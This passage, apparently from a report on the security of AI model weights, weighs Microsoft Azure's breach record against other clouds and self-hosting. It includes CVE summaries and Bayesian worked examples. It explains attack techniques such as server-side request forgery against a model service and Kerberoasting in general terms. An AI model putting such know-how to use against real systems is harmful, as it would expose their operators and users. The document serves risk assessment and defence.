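Flaws in the AI services are more relevant to weights. Azure OpenAI had two very similar ones within a year. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53767*, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, gives the first, from August 2025, the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-45499 Azure OpenAI Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) scores the second, from July 2026, at 9.9 and lists it as unexploited. An outside researcher reported the second flaw.

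Both were *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request on the attacker's behalf. For example, if a model service fetches images from addresses that users supply, an attacker might supply an internal address that only Microsoft's machines can reach. The request would then have the server's own access to the network. Cloud machines commonly get their access tokens from such an internal address. An attacker who got the token of a machine that loads weights might be able to read the weights, if the token worked from elsewhere.

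It isn't clear whether either flaw could have let an attacker reach the model weights. Microsoft's description of the 2026 flaw doesn't specify which systems were exposed, and in a well-designed service, the part that handles users' requests has no access to weights. The scores indicate that the damage could have spread beyond the faulty component and that confidential data was at risk, but that data might have been customers' prompts, which are much easier to reach than the model.

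Microsoft's other AI services had access-control flaws in the same period. An April 2026 flaw in Foundry, with a severity score of 9.8, let someone without an account gain higher privileges (STAR Labs, *CVE-2026-32213*, 2026). Another, in May, affected AI agents that customers publish from Foundry to Microsoft 365 (Microsoft, *CVE-2026-35435*). A July 2025 flaw in Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to train models, scored 8.8 and required an existing account to exploit (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-49746*, 2025). Microsoft lists the April 2026 and July 2025 flaws as unexploited.

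That makes five known flaws in AI services between July 2025 and July 2026, with no public sign that anyone used them to take weights. The lack of evidence is more reassuring about criminals than about states. When Microsoft reports that nobody exploited a flaw, it means it saw no exploitation, and the intruders in Connect Health went unnoticed for as long as 109 days.

### Which causes recur?

The most common problem is missing checks on identity and permission. They were behind the 2023 break-in to Microsoft's email service, the actor token flaw, and several of the 2026 flaws in Entra ID and Foundry. Microsoft fixes each flaw quickly once it learns of it, but new ones keep appearing in both old and new code. The actor token came from a legacy service, while the Connect Health flaw came from a change made more than two years into the reform. Retiring old systems will therefore remove only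 part of the problem.

Neglected keys, accounts and services are another recurring problem. In 2023 attackers used an unretired key and an old test account. Mollema's actor tokens and the expired certificate in Connect Health came from services that most customers had no reason to know about. Microsoft has made real progress by removing unused apps, and the expired certificate had no remaining value to a thief. The pattern is still a concern for weights, because old checkpoints don't expire as certificates do. A copy of last year's model stays useful to an attacker until better models are freely available.

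Attackers also still regularly get in with stolen credentials. Storm-2139 used customers' keys, the durabletask attackers used release secrets, and the June worm collected developers' tokens. The source of the credentials has shifted from Microsoft's corporate systems in 2023 towards its customers and public code. This is probably because Microsoft's internal defences have improved, although attackers may simply have moved to easier targets.

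Outsiders still find many of the worst problems. The State Department, Wiz, Mollema and ProPublica each discovered something that Microsoft had missed or chosen to accept. Microsoft itself found the August 2026 Entra flaw and the Connect Health flaw, which is an improvement, though attackers had already found the second.

Two kinds of security failure from 2023 seem to have stopped. No one has publicly reported another case of tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft signing key, and Microsoft has since moved nearly all the machines that sign Entra ID tokens to confidential computing. No one has reported another intruder getting in, as Midnight Blizzard did, through an account protected only by a password. Open storage is harder to judge. In early 2024, a few months into the reform, the security company SOCRadar found an unprotected Azure server containing passwords and keys for internal Microsoft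 systems. Microsoft later closed off public access to its storage on a large scale, which should have made such mistakes much rarer.

Microsoft has done best where it could apply one rule everywhere and count the exceptions, for example by requiring a second factor for every log-in or closing storage to the internet. It has done less well on errors in program logic, which it can't count until someone finds them. Most of the remaining routes to model weights involve such errors in the services that control who may read a file or load a model.

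## Should the record raise or lower confidence in Microsoft and other large clouds?

People who know this record well draw opposite conclusions from it. Senator Ron Wyden, who has pressed the US government to act against Microsoft since 2023, thinks the company is negligent and more hacks are inevitable. RAND's researchers argue more broadly that states have broken into organisations of every kind, including ones that spent heavily on security. Microsoft's leaders believe their reform is working. OpenAI and Anthropic have expressed their view mostly through contracts to buy computing capacity on Azure.

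They largely agree about what happened, but disagree about how much we can infer about the safety of a weights file from a break-in to an email system, and about whether another custodian would have done better.

### More failures, or more attacks?

The case for lower confidence starts with identity systems, because every other defence in a cloud relies on them to establish who is making a request. Microsoft's identity systems have failed in similar ways since 2023, most seriously in Storm-0558's break-in and in the flaw that Mollema found. These repeated failures probably reflect a weakness in how Microsoft designs or reviews that software.

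Microsoft also understated how far the 2023 failure reached. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could sign tokens for many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. CISA also found gaps in Microsoft's public statements about the key's other uses and about whether the attackers could have reached internal servers or more keys.

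Microsoft's defenders can answer that the most attacked company will have the most breaches, however good its security is. Microsoft has more than a billion customers and runs email for governments that spies want to read. In an invented example, a large cloud company faces 10,000 serious attempts a year, of which one in 5,000 succeeds, while a smaller rival faces 500, of which one in 1,000 succeeds. On average, the large company suffers two breaches a year and the rival one every two years, even though an attempt on the rival is five times as likely to work.

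That is a good reason not to rank companies by their number of known breaches, but it is a weaker defence of Microsoft in 2023, because the Board found that other large clouds had controls that Microsoft lacked. Some of Microsoft's loudest critics sell competing products, but CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes that this "doesn't necessarily mean they're wrong".

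Microsoft's popularity as a target also creates a risk for anyone who keeps weights there. A spy who breaks in to read a minister's email is then inside the company that runs GPT-6.2 Astra, and may look for its weights too. A data centre that held only models would attract fewer intruders looking for other things.

### Size as a weakness and a strength

A company as big as Microsoft has a very large *attack surface*, the places where an attacker could try to get in. Its monthly security update fixed about 200 flaws in June 2026 and more than 1,200 in November, according to TechRadar's *You do increase the risk of something going wrong*. RAND found that an organisation with strong security against one category of attack is still open to the others.

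The rise in fixes is hard to interpret. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, attributes the recent trouble to AI, which finds old flaws that nobody knew about. If he is right, most of November's flaws already existed in June, and Microsoft is safer for having fixed them. But attackers are also using AI to search for flaws, and companies that write software faster with AI may be adding new ones. The monthly total depends on how hard people looked, so it can't show how many flaws remain.

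Most of this software also has nothing to do with weights. A flaw in Outlook helps a thief only if it leads to a person or system that can read the weights. On Azure's own servers, Microsoft can install a fix everywhere without waiting for customers, which is a clear advantage over software that customers run themselves. In *AI agents must be given limited access to network* (Aryan, 2026), Mike Yeh, a Microsoft vice-president, said attackers were still using flaws from 2020 this year because organisations hadn't installed the fixes.

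Microsoft's resources are the best argument for higher confidence. In 2021 it promised to spend $20 billion on security over five years, or about $4 billion a year. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, and a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Few AI developers could match a state's spending for long, but a hyperscaler can. It can also design its own security chips and put one in every new server, which smaller custodians can't do.

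Comparing Microsoft's security budget with an attacker's makes Microsoft look stronger than it is, because Microsoft has to spread its money over all its products, while an attacker can spend everything on one target. US intelligence agencies have also had severe breaches, despite their money, secrecy and vetted staff.

Microsoft also has *telemetry*, activity records from its products, on a scale that few can match. In 2025 it reported more than 100 trillion security signals a day. This let it count Storm-0940's failed log-ins at eight organisations, whereas a developer guarding only its own network would see only the attempts on itself.

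The 2023 break-in shows the limit of that advantage. Microsoft had far more data than the State Department, whose analysts caught the intruders with one well-chosen alert called Big Yellow Taxi. The Board thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the attack by looking for tokens that its own systems would never have produced. Microsoft improved its identity monitoring within weeks, but intruders in Entra Connect Health still went unnoticed for up to 109 days in 2026. Telemetry is a strong defence against familiar attacks on many customers, but it works less well when attackers use a new method on a single system.

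### Does Microsoft profit from weak security?

Wyden (2025) gives the fullest argument that commercial pressure makes Microsoft unsafe, in a letter asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. His main example is the 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a large non-profit hospital network. A contractor clicked on a malicious link in Bing search results. From the contractor's laptop, the attackers gained control of the server that manages Ascension's accounts, spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole data on 5.6 million patients.

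They used a technique called *Kerberoasting*. In a Windows network, any ordinary account can request a ticket for a service, and Windows encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. The attacker then guesses passwords offline until one matches. RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s, makes each guess quick, and Microsoft left it enabled by default although experts had warned about it for more than a decade.

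Wyden's staff raised this with Microsoft in July 2024. In October the company published technical advice and promised an update to disable RC4, but it still hadn't released the update eleven months later. Microsoft argued that switching RC4 off completely would break many customers' systems. In December 2025 it announced that it would disable RC4 by default by mid-2026.

Wyden says such delays happen because Microsoft sells security products to the customers its software exposes, "like an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". The 2023 email breach partly fits his account. The log that revealed the intruders was a paid extra, and the British victims didn't have it. This made it harder for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity by the group. In July 2023, Microsoft announced it would give more customers such logs at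 no extra charge.

Windows defaults are some evidence of how Microsoft balances a known danger against inconvenience, but little evidence of how Azure stores weights, because Microsoft can configure its own servers more strictly than its customers configure theirs. Microsoft would face the same tradeoff in deciding whether to tightly limit outgoing data or require two people to approve access to weights, since either measure would inconvenience its own engineers and AI customers.

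Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, thought that commercial pressure would also push Microsoft the other way. In 2024, Cybersecurity Dive quoted him describing an "awakening" to the danger that customers would lose confidence in its products and leave. Wyden doubts that this pressure works. *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*, from his office, argues that because Microsoft dominates the market and the government has not acted, the company's security record has had no effect on its federal contracts.

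They may both be right, about different customers. A hospital can't easily abandon Windows, but OpenAI has been free since April 2026 to serve its products from any cloud, and it knows how much a theft would hurt it. So market pressure should protect weights better than it protects hospitals. That pressure is still limited, because OpenAI is already committed to buying much more from Azure, and a developer short of chips will put up with a lot from a supplier that has them. The shortage also makes OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts weak evidence that they trust Azure's security, since they would probably have bought the capacity anyway.

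### How much is a self-reported reform worth?

Microsoft's case rests on how much it changed after 2023. It expanded the Secure Future Initiative to include the Review Board's recommendations and the lessons of Midnight Blizzard, and tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security milestones (*Security above all else*, 2024). Bret Arsenault, then its chief cybersecurity adviser, told Cybersecurity Dive that every team had a named person accountable for security. Because these changes affect people's careers, they are harder for employees to ignore than a slogan would be.

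Rob Joyce, who sat on the Review Board that criticised Microsoft, saw early signs of progress. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) described "significant effort by Microsoft" to clear out old technology and improve basic security. But he wrote that in April 2024, when the reform was five months old and it was too early to judge much of its results.

By September 2026 Microsoft's leaders were also claiming results, according to Geller (2026) in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, but almost all the figures come from the company itself. Microsoft writes in *Operationalizing security* that security transformation "is measured in execution, not in policies". That is a sensible standard, but outsiders can't apply it without access to the systems. Microsoft's mistaken account of how the signing key leaked is one reason to want that access.

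In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommended timely disclosure of incidents, independent audits and verifiable data as ways to manage highly advanced AI models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. An independent audit of the Secure Future Initiative's figures, published in full, would apply the same principle to Microsoft.

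A new Azure feature could let customers monitor some of Microsoft's access to their systems. According to Aryan, Nadella announced in Paris in October that customers would be able to keep evidence of "qualifying" access by Microsoft's operators. Microsoft designed the feature for governments and companies worried about foreign control of their data. If it also covered the machines that run OpenAI's models, OpenAI could see when Microsoft's staff accessed them. Its usefulness would depend on which kinds of access qualify, and on whether the evidence would survive an attacker who had already taken over the system that records it.

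Microsoft also deserves credit for disclosure. Outsiders can criticise it in detail partly because it has revealed so much, and a more secretive company might look better without being safer.

Microsoft's disclosures have been less useful when people needed them quickly. In 2023 some victims mistook its warnings for spam and ignored them, so the FBI decided to contact every identified account owner. A month before the FBI contacted Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, he received a message asking him to change his password. He thought it might be fraudulent and changed the password without using its link.

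### Would another custodian do better?

Google is the best evidence that a company can recover from this kind of failure. In 2009 a hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora hit more than two dozen companies, including Google, and RAND cites a report that the intruders could alter Google's source code. Google then rebuilt its identity system, and by 2024 the Review Board was citing Google as an example for Microsoft to follow.

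Researchers link the same attackers to the worst breaches at both Google and Microsoft. The Board reported that the security industry connects Storm-0558 to Aurora and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID log-in devices. Lawfare wrote that the group had been refining its methods for at least 15 years. Microsoft therefore had plenty of warning that someone was after the keys to cloud identity systems. Google's recovery is encouraging for Microsoft's reform, but it is a single example, and Google had more than a decade to show results before the Board's comparison, while Microsoft has had three years.

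Even Google's stronger systems didn't stop an employee from taking AI secrets. In 2024 US prosecutors charged one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year. Documents are much smaller than model weights, but the case shows that a good log-in system does little to stop theft by someone with authorised access.

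Amazon has had no public failure of its identity system comparable to Microsoft's in 2023. In its best-known cloud breach, in 2019, a former Amazon employee used a misconfigured firewall at Capital One, an American bank, to steal data on about 100 million people. The configuration mistake was Capital One's, but the attack used server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw that Microsoft later fixed in Azure OpenAI. Amazon's record looks better than Microsoft's, though no public body has investigated it as thoroughly as the Board did Microsoft's.

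In March 2025 a hacker offered for sale log-in records that he claimed came from Oracle Cloud, and Oracle denied that its cloud had been breached. It later told customers that an intruder had taken usernames from two obsolete servers, which it didn't count as part of its main cloud. Microsoft's record includes similar problems with forgotten servers. That autumn, criminals used a zero-day in Oracle's business software to steal many companies' data and demand money. Oracle's narrow denial of the cloud breach seems worse than Microsoft's slow correction of its crash-dump account, because customers needed to know at once whether to change their passwords. Yet the Board had praised Oracle for giving each customer separate keys, so the company with the better design may still tell its customers less.

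CoreWeave has no publicly known breach on the scale of Microsoft's, but it is young and much smaller, and nobody has examined it as the Board examined Microsoft. It does sell far fewer products, so attackers have fewer places to try. It isn't a fully separate alternative to Microsoft, which was its largest customer in 2024 and supplied about 62% of its revenue. Some work that customers believe is on Microsoft's machines may be running on CoreWeave's.

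A laboratory could also keep the weights on its own machines, which would remove the threat from the cloud company's staff and other tenants. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although he expected this to become rarer. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most laboratories at SL2 or SL3, which roughly matches the anonymous grades reported in December 2026. Moving weights from Azure to a laboratory's own building would replace a large, heavily attacked custodian with a smaller one that has less experience of state attackers.

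The strongest alternative is a site designed to run trained models at SL5, which RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes. These sites would strictly separate systems, pass data through devices that physically allow it to travel in only one direction, and check critical components with mathematical proof. The researchers think organisations could build them today with proven technology. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They could not replace the service that answers ordinary customers in three parts of the world, but a hyperscaler would be a natural company to build them.

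| Custodian | Main reason for confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Great resources and telemetry; the most closely examined reform | Repeated identity flaws; progress figures that outsiders can't check |
| Google | Rebuilt its identity system after a state attack | An engineer charged with copying AI secrets for about a year |
| Amazon | No comparable public failure of its log-in system | Less public scrutiny than Microsoft has had |
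| Oracle | Separate keys for each customer | Forgotten servers, and a misleadingly narrow denial in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Fewer products to attack | Short history, smaller company, little outside scrutiny |
| A laboratory's own machines | No other tenants and no cloud staff | Researchers' need for access; less experience of state attackers |
| A purpose-built SL5 site | Designed for the most capable states | Too restrictive for ordinary commercial use |

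Microsoft's record should also slightly lower confidence in other large clouds, including Amazon's and Google's, because it shows that money and expertise don't guarantee protection from state attackers. It should lower confidence in Microsoft more, because the Board found that the others already had defences that would have stopped or limited the 2023 attack.

### How much does a quiet record prove?

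Several of these custodians look safer than Microsoft mainly because less has become public about them. RAND warns that a study of detected attacks alone "would systematically underestimate" what advanced attackers can do. US spy agencies, for instance, carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the public learned the number only when the *Washington Post* reported it two years later.

A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that a custodian can protect its weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose we start by giving a custodian a 30% chance of being able to withstand a determined state, in which case there is no theft to report. If it can't, suppose there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen something, and a 30% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft. There would then be an 85% chance of hearing nothing even if the custodian couldn't protect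 its weights (1 − 0.5 × 0.3), so hearing nothing should raise the estimate from 30% to only about 34%.

A lack of reported thefts would be better evidence of security against criminals. If the public would hear of nine in ten thefts by criminals, and the other figures stayed the same, hearing of none would raise the estimated probability that a custodian is strong against criminals from 30% to about 44%.

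The lack of any reported theft of model weights also counts slightly more in Microsoft's favor than it would for a custodian that few people examine. Journalists, rival security companies and governments examine Microsoft constantly, and it must report material incidents to investors, so news of a theft from Azure would be more likely to come out than news of a similar theft from CoreWeave.

### A worked example

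The same arithmetic applies to breaches and progress reports. The figures below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

Start again with a 30% chance that a holder of weights could withstand a determined state. Then its identity systems suffer serious breaches. Suppose that such breaches would be 50% likely at a holder that could withstand a state, because even good companies have bad years, and 90% likely at one that couldn't. The new estimate is:

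(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.15 ÷ 0.78, or about 19%

The holder then reforms and publishes encouraging figures. Suppose that this is 95% likely if it could withstand a state and 85% likely if it couldn't. The estimate rises only to about 21%:

(0.192 × 0.95) ÷ (0.192 × 0.95 + 0.808 × 0.85) ≈ 0.21

The breaches are stronger evidence than the progress figures. They were nearly twice as likely at a weak holder as at a strong one, while good progress figures were only about 1.1 times as likely at a strong holder as at a weak one. Almost any large company under pressure would reform and find encouraging numbers to publish, even one whose weights a state could still steal. The figures may describe real improvements without showing that those improvements are enough.

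Microsoft's critics and defenders disagree mostly about the 50%. Someone who believes that the most attacked company will suffer breaches whatever it does might put it at 80%, and the breaches would lower the estimate only from 30% to 28%. Someone who agrees with the Board that the 2023 intrusion was preventable might say 20%, which would lower the estimate to 9%. The Board's comparison with other clouds is evidence against the 80%, since it identified ordinary practices that would have prevented the attack. The 20% seems too low for a company that runs so many systems.

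The table starts from 21% and adds one new piece of evidence at a time.

| New evidence | Chance if the holder could withstand a state | Chance if it couldn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean security certificate | 98% | 95% | 22% |
| Another good progress report from the holder | 95% | 85% | 23% |
| Two years in which the weights' owner checks an independent access log and finds nothing wrong | 90% | 60% | 29% |
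| A published outside inspection that confirms strong protection for the weights | 70% | 35% | 35% |
| A skilled outside team tries for months to take the weights and fails | 80% | 20% | 52% |
| The same team succeeds | 20% | 80% | 6% |

A test by an outside team changes the estimate most because a weak holder would probably fail it. RAND recommends such exercises, in which outsiders imitate the attackers a company expects to face. A strong holder might fail too, because testers usually start with advantages, such as an employee's account, that a real attacker would have to obtain. The test is also less severe than a state operation. If most weak holders could also keep out a team with a modest budget, passing the test would tell us much less than the table suggests.

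The holder also has to announce the test in advance and publish the result either way. A weak holder that secretly ran five separate tests would have a 67% chance of at least one good result (1 − 0.8⁵). If it published only a success, that result would raise the estimate to just 28%.

Further breaches would lower the estimate by less than the first ones did, unless they revealed something new. If the same underlying weakness caused the 2023 email breach and the actor token flaw, counting them as independent evidence would lower the estimate too much. But the token flaw came 20 months into the reform, so it is better evidence about Microsoft's present security than the breach is.

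### Which attackers?

Against criminals, the record supports fairly high confidence, and the reform has probably raised it. Criminals have breached Microsoft before. RAND cites the theft of source code in 2022 by Lapsus$, an extortion group, and other criminals have since misused customers' keys and tampered with public code. But criminals usually rely on stolen passwords, exposed files and unpatched software, the areas where the Secure Future Initiative has made its most measurable gains. The lack of any reported theft of weights is also stronger evidence of security here. A criminal group might still get lucky, for example through a researcher's infected computer, but it would then have to copy a terabyte without anyone noticing.

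The record should lower confidence that Microsoft can withstand the ordinary operations of state groups, which SL4 covers, below what its size and budget would suggest. The two groups that got in during 2023 relied on an old test account and a key that Microsoft should have retired, far short of a state's best tools. Nobody has publicly reported a similar state intrusion since, which restores some of the lost confidence. The invented example, which ended at 21%, fits this kind of attacker best, and it shows that progress reports alone can't restore the rest.

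Microsoft's record hardly matters for judging whether it could stop an attack that is a state's top priority, because confidence should have been very low to begin with. Stopping such an attack takes SL5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines only as a level that "could plausibly thwart" it. An ordinary cloud region, whose machines answer strangers' requests from the internet, isn't built for that, whoever runs it. If the breaches lowered an observer's confidence from 3% to 1%, a government deciding where to keep a dangerous model would make the same choice at either figure. Even with a clean record since 2023, Microsoft would need different buildings and a different kind of service to withstand such an attack.
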